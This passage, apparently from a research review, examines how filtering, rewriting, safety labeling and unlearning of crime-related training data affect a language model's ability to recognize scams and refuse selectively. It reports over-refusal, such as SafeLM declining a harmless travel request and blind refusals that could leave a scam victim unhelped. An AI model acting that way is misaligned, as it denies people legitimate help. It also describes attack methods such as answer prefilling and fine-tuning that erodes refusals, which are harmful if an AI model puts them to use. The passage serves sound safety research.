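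Li and colleagues explain their findings with superposition, an idea from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). On this view, a network represents each feature of a text, such as its language or its rudeness, as a direction in the space of its activations. A space with M dimensions can fit only M directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat.

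"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrates superposition with a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

Rare features can have overlapping directions without adding much to a model's loss. If two features each occur in one text in a thousand, independently of each other, they occur together in only one text in a million, so their overlap seldom causes confusion. Training also minimizes the average loss over all tokens, and mistakes about a rare feature barely affect that average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that frequent and important features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare ones are packed together. In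 a heavily filtered corpus, toxicity would be rare, so its direction might lie close to that of a common, unrelated concept. A detector that uses this direction would give false alarms whenever the common concept appears, and steering along it would disturb both concepts.

To measure this, Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other:

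Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a vector of length one. A value of 0 means that the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it shares a line with at least one of them. The absolute value is there because two exactly opposite directions are just as dependent as two identical ones. When N features share M dimensions and N is greater than M, some entanglement is unavoidable:

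largest Eᵢ ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

For 12 features in four dimensions, this gives √(8 / 44), or about 0.43. However the network arranges its directions, at least one pair will have an absolute cosine of at least this value.

The researchers trained small networks of this size on sequences from three artificial sources with four features each, and made one source rarer than the other two. The rare source's features were more entangled than the rest. As that source's share of the data grew, the entanglement of its features fell toward the level of the others, about 0.8.

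This doesn't settle what happens in a real language model. The bound can never exceed 1/√M, and Li and colleagues report a hidden size of 1,024 for Olmo-1B, which makes the limit about 0.03. A model that size has room to keep toxicity almost entirely separate from everything else, so lack of space alone doesn't force much overlap. The explanation also works only if training leaves rare concepts poorly separated when there is room to separate them better. Li and colleagues didn't measure entanglement in Olmo-1B, where the number of features is unknown. The probe and steering results fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that models learn better from more examples.

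Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from full-size training runs in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied about two dozen kinds of fact, such as which company a chief executive leads, and counted how often the two names appeared together in the training data. For each kind, they tested whether a single linear formula could reproduce the step from one name to the other inside the model. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the formulas worked reliably once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in the training data. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the threshold was about 4,000 times. It didn't matter when in training the pairs appeared.

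Frequency seems to determine whether a model represents something linearly, and larger models may need fewer examples, although Merullo and colleagues warn that three models are too few to be sure. They also found an exception in the 7-billion-parameter model, which could name a star's constellation 84% of the time even though a typical star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times and the linear formula worked poorly. A model can evidently know something without representing it linearly, so a weak probe result doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

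### A larger test with a different result

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia (2023) found no general loss of detection when they filtered toxic text from the training data of models with up to 8.3 billion parameters (*Adding Instructions during Pretraining*). They replaced the 4% of training samples that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more with non-toxic samples, so the amount of text stayed the same. To test detection without fine-tuning, they put 32 labeled examples in the prompt and asked, for instance, whether a new text was offensive or lewd. Filtering raised the largest model's average AUC from 54.7 to 61.0. In four comparisons with smaller models, the average rose three times and fell once, by 0.6 points.

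These scores are close to guessing. Several of the smaller models scored between 50 and 51 without any filter, and a test can't measure the loss of an ability that a model never had. The same problem affects a follow-up, where the group deleted 2.5% of documents without replacing them and reported that detection fell by 8%. If that model started near 50 like others of its size, it ended at about 46, which is worse than guessing and looks more like noise than lost knowledge. The models Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned scored near 89, so that study's results deserve more weight even though its models were smaller.

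Prabhumoye and colleagues suggest that filtering might help detection because a model trained only on polite text assigns abusive words a lower probability, which could make abuse stand out. If so, a model could detect some harmful text by its low probability, but only when that text looks unusual.

### From rude words to plausible lies

According to Welbl and colleagues, Perspective defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Context and culture affect that judgment, but most of the evidence is in the words. The fraudulent invoice email may contain nothing objectionable, which is why the clerk has to call the supplier. Removing crime knowledge should therefore weaken detection of this kind of fraud less than removing abusive text weakens detection of abuse, because the decisive fact has to come from outside the model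 anyway. Cruder scams can be recognized by their wording, such as urgent deadlines and unlikely prizes, so the toxicity results are a better guide to them. Those results suggest a real but modest loss, some of which a company could probably recover by fine-tuning the model on labeled scams.

The experiments also removed a different kind of text from the one a crime filter would target. A 4chan post is an example of abuse, whereas crime knowledge consists largely of explanations. The crime equivalent of that post is a scam email. The findings of Longpre and Li and their colleagues therefore bear on whether to keep examples. They suggest that a developer who deletes fraud manuals should be cautious about also deleting the collections of real scam messages that banks and researchers publish. The choice is difficult for simple frauds, because an example can also be used as a template.

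The side effects of imperfect classifiers probably carry over more directly to crime filtering. Perspective tends to give high toxicity scores to harmless text that mentions minorities or uses African-American English. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering with it hurt their models' ability to predict text about women and ethnic minorities, and tweets in that dialect, more than it did for other groups. Similarly, a fraud filter that mistakes victims' accounts for scams could leave a model worst at understanding fraud victims, who most need its help.

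The largest uncertainty is whether larger models would lose as much. The clear losses all occurred in models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than current commercial ones. If larger models need fewer examples, as Merullo and colleagues tentatively suggest, an imperfect filter may leave plenty. In a corpus of 400 million pages of which 0.9% promote illegal activity, a classifier with a recall of 75% would miss about 900,000 of those pages. The thresholds for facts were in the thousands of examples. Fraud is a looser concept than the name of a chief executive and may take more examples to learn, but the filtered corpus would still give a large model a great deal of text about crime to learn from.

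## Refusing questions about a subject the model was never taught

Rathi and Radford found that a model that never learned medicine was easier to train to refuse medical questions, although the toxicity results would suggest the opposite. After refusal training, one of their filtered models refused medical questions about twice as often as a model trained on everything, and it still answered ordinary requests. But every medical question in their test called for a refusal, whereas a model should answer many questions about crime.

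### Filtering words inside a document

Web pages mix subjects. Rathi and Radford trained their models on FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. By their count, about 77% of its documents contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Deleting whole documents therefore removes a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical sentences in the rest. A model can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages.

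The alternative is to filter single tokens, which the team did in two ways. With loss masking, the model reads the whole document, but training ignores how well it predicts the medical tokens. Training then minimizes

−Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. With token removal, software also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. Take the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch." Under masking, the model still sees the catheter and uses it to predict what follows, so it may learn something about catheters. Under removal it sees a gap, which prevents this but makes the text less coherent.

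Both methods need a label for every token. To produce the labels, the team ran documents through Google's Gemma 2 9B and used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features that people can interpret. They selected 600 features that an AI model had judged to be medical, and labeled a token as medical if at least two of these were unusually active on it. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens with some medical activity, so that it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. The team used these labels to train a classifier that needs less compute. It reads the context on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. Its F1 on web documents was 0.894.

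A token filter could help with pages like the MITRE ATT&CK entry on stolen passwords by blanking out the description of the attack and keeping the advice on detecting it. It would help less with a fraud warning, where the same words often describe both the method and the warning sign.

Labels for crime would probably also be less reliable, since they would have to reflect a passage's purpose as well as its subject. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. In larger models, a stricter threshold compensated for a poor classifier but reduced general ability somewhat.

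### How much medicine the models lost

The team trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect of filtering by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical articles as badly as a filtered one. For the largest model, token removal reduced this to less than 1/7,000 of the computation used in training, and document filtering reduced it to about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size.

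These ratios correspond to much smaller differences in model size, because the team gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore makes the largest model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model 84 times smaller (√7,000), with about 22 million parameters. The equivalent for document filtering is about 330 million. The smallest model in the series had 61 million, so the 7,000-fold figure presumably extrapolates beyond the data and is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

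The filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no visible effect on subjects further from medicine. The team then asked the largest models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. The token-filtered models' answers were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's.

The wrong answers were often fluent. The model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as the ways adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model answered that a cold occurs when the temperature is below 40°F. Lack of knowledge alone didn't make these models refuse to answer. A bank customer who asked a model with similar gaps about a suspicious message might get a false answer that sounds just as confident,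 which could be more dangerous than a refusal.

Rathi and Radford then retrained the models on medical articles until they predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they did the same with a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, loss masking took three times as much, and document filtering took 1.5 times as much. Before retraining, the RMU model performed by far the worst on medical text, so initial performance was a poor predictor of how much retraining a model would need.

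Glarou and Jaggi later found a smaller advantage for token filtering in models of up to about a billion parameters. Their largest token-filtered model needed 2.2 times as much retraining as a document-filtered one, whereas Rathi and Radford's figures imply a ratio of nearly nine at 1.8 billion parameters. Both of Glarou and Jaggi's models needed very little retraining, about 230,000 tokens (roughly the length of two novels) and 100,000 tokens respectively. The amount of retraining may exaggerate how quickly the knowledge returns, because a model retrained on journal articles also picks up their style, which improves its predictions without teaching it much medicine.

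### Training the models to refuse

The probes described earlier had shown that filtered models can still tell medical from non-medical text. Rathi and Radford tested whether refusal training could use this ability. They took their 1.8-billion-parameter models, already trained as chatbots, and trained them further on two datasets. The models learned to give one-sentence refusals to questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of health questions that people often type into search engines. They also learned to respond normally to everyday requests from Alpaca, from which the team had removed the medical ones. The team then tested the models on questions they had not seen, and repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds.

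The model trained with token removal refused held-out medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more everyday requests. The loss-masking model refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused everyday requests almost as often as medical ones.

That last result matters because EleutherAI and Anthropic both filtered whole documents. But it depended partly on how the models had to refuse. In a variant of the experiment where they learned to output a single special refusal token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model seldom refused everyday requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on medical ones. So document filtering doesn't necessarily ruin refusal training, though it showed none of the benefit of token removal.

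The test measures only whether the model can tell health questions from everyday requests, which are very different. The team didn't report refusals for questions just outside medicine, such as those about biology. A model that had learned to refuse anything that sounded scientific could have done just as well.

### Seen and unseen text

Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal training is easy for a filtered model because the model only has to separate the kind of text it was trained on from the kind it wasn't. It doesn't need medical knowledge to refuse medical questions it can't answer.

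A model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary and adjusts them when the token appears in training. With token removal, a token that occurs only in medical passages rarely appears, so its numbers presumably stay close to their starting values. A question containing several such tokens would look unlike any other input, and refusal training could teach the model to refuse based on that difference. This mechanism is a guess, but it fits the weaker result for loss masking, where the model read the medical tokens.

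Research on hallucination makes the idea more plausible. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found directions in the activations of Google's Gemma models that indicate whether the model knows the person or thing a question is about. Strengthening the direction for unknown entities made the 2-billion-parameter version refuse nearly every question, and removing it sharply reduced refusals. The direction already existed in the base model, so chatbot training could build on it.

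A model can refuse because it lacks knowledge or because a request is harmful, and these two kinds of refusal may share internal mechanisms. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared them using matched prompts and found a common internal commitment to refuse, with features specific to each kind emerging sharply only in the final layers. Training a model to refuse on safety grounds could therefore conceivably draw on a signal that actually indicates an unfamiliar subject.

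Rathi and Radford see no contradiction with the toxicity experiments. An insult consists largely of words that a filtered model has already seen in harmless contexts, so the model has to judge how the writer uses them. A medical question, by contrast, contains terms the model has rarely seen.

The explanation doesn't account for the unfiltered model, which had no unseen subject to detect yet handled the original refusal test better than the document-filtered one. A model may be able to tell which questions to refuse either by knowing a subject well or by not knowing it at all, and document filtering may have left the model in between, familiar with the vocabulary but with little understanding of the subject. The team didn't test this. If the explanation is right, a model might also refuse harmless questions about other subjects it has rarely encountered, such as an obscure trade. Everyday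 requests like those in Alpaca probably wouldn't reveal this.

### A boundary inside the removed subject

Unfamiliarity can help a model recognize that a question falls within a removed subject, but it helps little in telling apart topics within that subject. Rathi and Radford checked this with the earlier test, in which probes had to separate neurology from infectious disease. They used the smallest models in the series, which have 61 million parameters. Only the token-filtered models did clearly worse than the unfiltered model. Token filtering therefore produced both the best refusals and the worst recognition of differences between topics, as the explanation would predict. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering does not allow fine-grained control over several removed subjects.

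The size of the models limits this evidence, because the gap between medical fields might close in larger models, as the gap between medical and non-medical text did.

*Mark, Don't Erase* tests refusals near a difficult boundary more directly, although its models kept the dangerous knowledge. Its method, Token Inoculation, puts a special token before hazardous sentences in a further round of pretraining. The model then learns to refuse hazardous questions without the token and to answer the same questions with it. The company running the model never supplies the token, so users normally get refusals.

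The researchers compared Token Inoculation with plain refusal training on Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. They used 166 ordinary virology exam questions, whose content overlaps heavily with hazardous biology. The model refused 97 of them after plain refusal training and 33 after Token Inoculation. Plain refusal training had not removed the model's knowledge of virology, so knowledge of a subject evidently isn't enough for precise refusals. The training also has to connect refusals to that knowledge.

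To test whether knowledge itself made a difference, the researchers varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100%. They measured selectivity as

S = 1 − (refusal rate on general exam questions) / (refusal rate on hazardous questions),

which is 1 if the model refuses only hazardous questions and 0 if it refuses both kinds equally often. Across 24 training runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be more selective. The rank correlation was 0.54, on a scale where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly. With longer written answers it was 0.68.

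These figures support the worry that ignorance makes refusals less selective, but they don't show how a filtered model would behave, because every run started from a model that already knew a lot of biology. The wrong answers in the training data may also have disrupted refusals in some way other than by reducing knowledge. The researchers repeated their main comparison in cybersecurity, where Token Inoculation again kept more useful ability than the alternatives at the same level of hazardous knowledge. Cybersecurity is closer to crime than biology is, but this comparison doesn't test whether knowledge makes refusals more selective.

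The two sets of results are compatible. A model may be able to refuse every question about a subject it has never learned, but knowing the answers seems to help when it must refuse only some of the questions.

### Two requests about one text message

Suppose a developer has filtered fraud out of the training data and then trained the model to refuse requests about fraud. One user asks the model to write a text message that appears to come from a bank, telling the customer that their card is blocked and giving a link to unblock it. Another user pastes in a message like this that they received and asks what it means. The model should refuse the first user and help the second.

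Both requests fall inside the removed subject, so the relevant evidence is the comparison of medical fields, where token filtering did worse, rather than the successful refusal test. If the model refuses whatever is unfamiliar, the same grounds for refusal apply to both users. This is an inference, since Rathi and Radford studied neither fraud nor pairs of requests like this one.

It might also refuse neither of them. "Card", "blocked" and "link" are everyday words that no developer would filter out, so a scam message may look familiar to the model. The model could even refuse the customer and answer the criminal. A worried customer is likely to ask whether the message is a scam, and may use terms that the filter removed, while a criminal has good reason to ask for a routine customer notice. Malware is more like medicine because it has a larger technical vocabulary, but defenders use that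 vocabulary too.

A filtered model would still understand the difference between "write this" and "explain this", because that difference is part of ordinary language. With enough examples of both kinds of request in post-training, it might learn to treat the two users differently without knowing anything about fraud. This would be harder if the criminal claimed to want a sample scam message for staff training, because the model could no longer infer the purpose from the wording.

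Filtering can lead a model to wrongly refuse to help the customer, and it can also weaken the answer if the model does help. A useful answer would explain that banks' names are easy to imitate and that the link probably leads to a page that collects passwords. If the filter had removed that information, the answer might resemble the one about botulism.

How developers write refusal examples could make the first problem worse. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split such examples into a stock refusal statement and an explanation of why the request was harmful. Training on the stock statements made models rely on superficial cues, so they had more trouble telling a question about shooting a person from one about shooting a photo. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. Rathi and Radford used one-sentence refusals. A developer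 could use explanations instead, but a model that knows nothing about fraud may learn to recite them without being able to apply them to a new case.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use knowledge. They suggest a company could offer the filtered model to the public and a full version to trusted users. A bank's fraud department might get the full version, but the customer with the suspicious message would probably use the public one.

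### What a refusal rate leaves out

A refusal rate on harmful requests would not reveal these problems, because a model that understands the scam and a model that merely finds the subject unfamiliar can both refuse to write the message. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Compositional Unalignment* when testing models that take both images and text. They had another model judge separately whether each reply showed awareness of the specific hazard, for example by naming it or warning about it, and whether it withheld the help the user had asked for.

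The two judgments give four outcomes, which Lee and colleagues defined for harmful requests. The last column of the table extends these outcomes to the customer's question.

| Outcome | Asked to write the bank message | Asked to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine refusal: recognizes the harm and refuses | Correct | Over-refusal, but the customer learns of the danger |
| Blind refusal: refuses without recognizing the harm | Safe, but for the wrong reason | Over-refusal, and the customer gets no warning |
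| Informed compliance: recognizes the harm and answers | Helps the criminal | Correct |
| Deflection: answers without recognizing the harm | Helps the criminal | May tell the customer that the message is genuine |

The refusal rate counts both genuine refusals, in which the model recognizes the harm, and blind refusals, in which it doesn't. Two models could each refuse 90 out of 100 requests to write scam messages, but one might recognize the harm in 80 of those requests and the other in only 10. The difference would matter as soon as customers started asking whether messages they had received were scams.

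Rathi and Radford counted refusals without judging whether the models recognized the subject of the questions. If their explanation is right, the token-removal model refused many questions without recognizing their subject. This was harmless in their experiment because the aim was to refuse all medical questions, but with crime, such refusals would hide a loss of the ability to recognize it, which a developer needs to detect.

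A model may detect a harm without mentioning it, so its reply is an imperfect test of recognition. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons models gave for not complying with requests and found that 23% of noncompliant replies gave no reason. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figure was 92%. The method used by Lee and colleagues would count such replies as failures to recognize harm, although in some cases the model may have recognized it. Testers could ask the model in a separate conversation what is wrong with the request, or use a probe to check whether its activations distinguish the two users.

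Recognition doesn't guarantee the right decision either. Pattison (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested 18 model configurations on requests to get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed an exception in the case at hand. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. In a majority of cases they discussed why the rule didn't deserve obedience, but they generally still declined to help. Pattison also uses the term "blind refusal", but to mean that the model disregards whether the rule is defensible, even when it has noticed the problem. If models treat questions about scams the same way, a model trained on data that includes crime knowledge could still recognize the customer's situation and refuse to explain the message.

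## Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

A developer could rewrite a page about fraud instead of deleting it, keeping the facts but presenting a description of a scam as a warning. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Safety Pretraining* with a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SafeLM.

### From a harm score to a rewritten page

First, two models score each document in FineWeb-Edu from 0 (safe for everyone) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the higher score counts. Together they found 95% of the documents that GPT-4o-mini, the reference judge, had rated 1 or more, and 75% of those it had rated 3 or more.

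Documents that score 0 stay as they are. If a document scores 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B rewrites it as, for example, a textbook chapter, a podcast script or a conversation between a parent and a child. The team prompts the model to keep the ideas, explain why any sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. Early prompts produced text so sanitized that it left out important details. They got better results by asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud.

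The team turned documents that score 4 or 5 into invented conversations in which someone asks for something harmful, such as help with fraud or malware, and an assistant declines and explains why. A model then turned these conversations into articles with a moral lesson.

The last step inserts a special token, called a harm marker, at random points in unsafe passages, so the model learns to predict it near harmful text. When the model writes an answer, a procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and discards the half that the marker is most likely to follow.

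Under the scoring criteria, a brief mention of a crime scores 3, detailed references to illegal activity score 4, and instructions score 5. A fraud manual would therefore be replaced with a refusal and lose most of its facts, much as it would with filtering. A detailed police warning might score 4 and lose its advice too, but a milder warning that scored 3 would keep its content in simpler form. Some of the classifier's mistakes would therefore do less damage than they would in a filter.

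Rewriting takes a lot of computation. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo et al., 2025) estimates that in the worst case it takes about a third as much as training a model on the same text. Using smaller models for the rewriting reduces this amount, and developers can reuse the rewritten text.

### One scam, before and after

Here is an invented forum post that would probably score 3:

> My cousin made good money phoning people and pretending to be their bank. He'd say their savings were in danger, and they'd move the money to him themselves. Anyone that gullible deserves it.

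A rewritten version might read:

> Some criminals phone people, pretend to be their bank, and say their savings are in danger. They ask the victims to move the money, which then goes to the criminals. This is fraud, and it works because frightened people don't stop to think. The victims are not to blame. A real bank never asks customers to move money to keep it safe, so anyone who gets such a call should hang up and ring the number on their card.

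Both versions describe the same scheme. The second leaves out the contempt for victims and adds an explanation and some advice. The rewriting model supplies those additions, so the method depends on another model that already contains knowledge of fraud.

A detector could learn the signs of the scam and a way to check from the second version, but not what such a call sounds like. The rewriting prompts would exclude a convincing message from a fake bank because it isn't safe out of context, but the toxicity experiments suggest that examples help detection. Real scams also arrive without warnings. A model that had only read about scams alongside warnings might take a missing warning as a sign that a message is harmless, though this is speculation.

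A criminal could learn the outline of this scam from either version, and the outline is most of what there is to know. Malware is again different, because a rewritten page can leave out the code.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) points out that a model trained on fully rewritten documents no longer sees unsafe inputs, and proposes keeping an unsafe opening and rewriting only what follows. The model would then read a scam message followed by a safe continuation, such as a warning. This would suit a detector better than full rewriting, but it would also leave a template for scams in the training data.

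### What the full recipe achieved

Maini and colleagues pretrained models on successive versions of the recipe, then gave them chatbot training that included refusals. After this training, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests. The team then fine-tuned them on school math problems, since even harmless fine-tuning of this kind tends to erode refusals. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model carried out.

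| Pretraining data | Attack success after math training | Average of nine general tests |
|---|---|---|
| All text, unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | not reported |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Harm markers added, with SafeBeam | 8.4% | not reported |

Filtering alone made the model less safe than no filtering, while the full recipe cut attack success by nearly 80%. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them.

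The data don't fully support that explanation. Before the math training, the filtered model had refused nearly every harmful request, so it could evidently tell which ones to refuse, but its refusals didn't last. The refusal examples and moral lessons teach behavior directly, so their effect is weak evidence about whether knowing about harm helps. The most relevant comparison is between the filtered model and the one that also read rewritten text, whose attack success rate was 10 points lower. Even here, the benefit may have come from the added explanations of why things are harmful rather than from the facts that rewriting preserved.

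The general scores don't show that the filtered model lost much knowledge either. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, it scored 34.6%, and the model trained on rewritten text scored 33.0%.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, compared models that switched from only safe text to the fuller recipe at the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or never. When the base models generated text without SafeBeam, the one that never switched was the least safe, and those that switched partway through were the safest. This supports the finding that filtering alone can backfire, although both experiments used the same data and methods.

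### Safety judgments between the sentences

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, June 2026) proposes leaving the text as it is and adding regular judgments of its safety. Software splits each document into segments of whole sentences, up to about 100 words long. A small classifier labels each segment as safe, or as unsafe with a category such as violence, and the software inserts the label directly after the segment. After an unsafe label, it also inserts the token that ends a document, so the model learns to stop there. Ordinary next-token prediction thus trains the model to judge the text it has just processed. SafeLM's markers, by contrast, are placed at random positions and may come before the harmful words.

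The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, then gave the base models the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. The attack success rate was 9.89% for the ordinary model and 2.92% for the model trained with these judgments, which the team calls safety reflections. It was 1.01% when each reflection also included a short hint about what came next in the text. Maini and colleagues measured 44% for their own ordinary base model on this kind of test, so the rates are comparable only within each study.

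A chatbot evidently needs reflections in post-training to use what it learned about harm in pretraining. Li, Tang and colleagues attacked their chatbots by writing the first few characters of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. The attack succeeded 64% of the time when neither training stage included reflections, 65% when only pretraining did, 18% when only post-training did, and 7% when both did.

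### SafeLM's unnecessary refusals

Li, Tang and colleagues also report that SafeLM refuses too many harmless requests. When one user asked for a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style, SafeLM refused, partly on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate. On 300 everyday requests, SafeLM scored 88.7% for helpfulness, compared with 93.7% for their ordinary model and 96.0% for their reflection model.

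Maini and colleagues had found no such problem when they tested their models on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. They compared models with nearly identical chatbot training, whereas Li, Tang and colleagues compared SafeLM with models that had different chatbot training and a sixth as much pretraining text. The refusals are a fault in SafeLM, but it isn't clear that rewriting caused them. SafeLM could also refuse a customer who asks about a suspicious message, since that request sounds more dangerous than one for a travel plan.

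### Direct tests of harm detection

Both groups tested recognition of harm in general. Sam and colleagues fitted probes to their models' activations using 500 safe and 500 unsafe web texts. The earlier the models had switched to the fuller recipe, the better the probes separated the two kinds of text. This improvement was slight without harm markers, which label harmful passages that the model still reads, and larger with them. Labeling harmful text therefore improved recognition most clearly, and rewriting contributed little.

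Li, Tang and colleagues tested whether their model could classify responses as safe or unsafe. It identified 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for a model that had seen reflections only in post-training, but its precision was lower, at 94.9% compared with 97.8%. The classifier that had supplied the labels identified 91.3% of unsafe responses on the same collection of tests. The advantage over post-training alone shrank as models grew to 4 billion parameters. The experiment didn't include a model trained on filtered text, so it shows that labels help recognition but not how much filtering would reduce it.

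Neither study tested whether a model could tell scam messages from genuine ones. The labels are also coarse. In two published examples, the reflection model began to answer a question about breaking into a car and another about tax fraud, then stopped both times with the verdict "Non-violent Illegal Acts". That label is enough to end a harmful answer, but it doesn't distinguish a scam from a warning about one. A developer could use labels that do, if a classifier could assign them reliably. Sam and colleagues expect that their approach would need more work for cybersecurity.

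### The knowledge that remains

The main objection to rewriting is that the knowledge stays in the model. Jiang and colleagues had Google's Gemini rewrite 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages without the abuse, which lowered their average toxicity score from 0.19 to 0.13. A small model fine-tuned on the result answered 92% of questions about facts in the original messages. Gemini had also chosen those facts and written the questions, which may have made the test easier, but cleaned-up text can clearly still teach facts.

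Li, Tang and colleagues tested this with invented drugs and effects. A model could learn that a particular drug causes heart failure, since patients need to know about side effects, but it was supposed to refuse when someone asked for a drug that causes heart failure. The filtered training data left out statements that went from a harmful effect to the drug that causes it, while the rewritten data kept those statements but described the effect as dangerous. They trained a 135-million-parameter model on each version, taught both models to refuse harmful questions, and then attacked them.

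| Training data | Attack by starting the answer | Attack by harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Filtered, with safety reflections | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Rewriting let more harmful knowledge through than filtering did, but the filtered model could also infer harmful answers from side effects. Similarly, a model that has read only fraud warnings might work out how to commit the fraud. The models tested were tiny and learned invented facts, so the percentages themselves don't apply to crime.

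The objection matters most for open-weight models. EleutherAI's filtered models resisted long retraining because they had to learn the missing knowledge, whereas a model trained on rewritten text may already have the knowledge and only have to stop refusing to share it. After Li, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned SafeLM on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, its attack success rate rose above 75%, as did the ordinary model's. The reflection model's rate stayed at 7%, but only while the developer could mix its own examples into the fine-tuning data and control the format of the prompts. Without those protections, the rate was 79.5%. These tests measure whether a model will answer more than they measure its knowledge, and nobody has compared how full-size models trained on filtered and rewritten text respond to retraining on crime.

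Maini and colleagues would accept part of the objection, since they want a model to know about sensitive subjects and handle them responsibly. Li, Tang and colleagues reply instead that filtering doesn't reliably remove the knowledge either. When they also deleted every mention of harmful effects from their artificial world, attacks almost never worked, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%. Their reply is convincing for simple frauds but weaker for sophisticated malware, where a filter may remove technical details that a model could not easily work out from a warning.

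## Removing knowledge from the weights by unlearning or confinement

Unlearning alters a finished model, so a developer who discovers a danger late can act on it without paying for another training run. But it may weaken the model's ability to recognize crime, because the best-known unlearning method disrupts how a model processes text about the unwanted subject. There seems to be no published test of whether a model can still detect phishing or malware after unlearning. The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity exams.

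### How RMU scrambles a subject

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released the WMDP exams and RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the method that Rathi and Radford later compared with filtering. For cybersecurity, they built the forget set by searching GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for terms such as "firewall bypass" and "data exfiltration" (smuggling data out of a network). A language model then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for practical detail about attacks, and they kept those that scored at least 9. The retain set was Wikipedia text.

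A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes on a vector of activations for every token. RMU picks one of the earlier layers and fine-tunes the model to minimize

L = (mean of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over forget tokens) + α · (mean of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over retain tokens).

Here h(t) is the layer's activation vector for token t, and h₀(t) is the original model's vector for the same token. u is a fixed unit vector in a random direction, c sets the target size of the activations, and α sets the weight of the retain set. The first term moves activations on attack text toward c·u, and the second keeps activations on Wikipedia text close to their original values.

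In a layer with only two dimensions, u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10 would give the target (6, 8). If the original model's activations are (1, 2) for "payload" and (3, 1) for "exploit", their squared distances from the target are 61 and 58. Training drives both vectors toward (6, 8). The closer they get, the less the later layers can distinguish the two words, because those layers receive the text only through this one.

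An earlier version of RMU steered activations toward a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding. Li, Pan and colleagues then found that a random direction worked equally well and that the important step was making the activations large. RMU changes the weights of only three layers, so later layers keep their knowledge from pretraining but receive input they can't process. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes the main effect as flooding the model with "junk" in hazardous contexts, although the model still couldn't access some of the knowledge even after the junk was removed.

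### A pasted script and a pasted email

An office worker might receive a script by email, paste it into a model treated with RMU, and ask whether it is safe to run. If the script contains commands and tool names like those in the forget set, the model's activations move toward the random vector. The later layers then have little information about what the script does, and the worker may get nonsense or a fluent but wrong answer.

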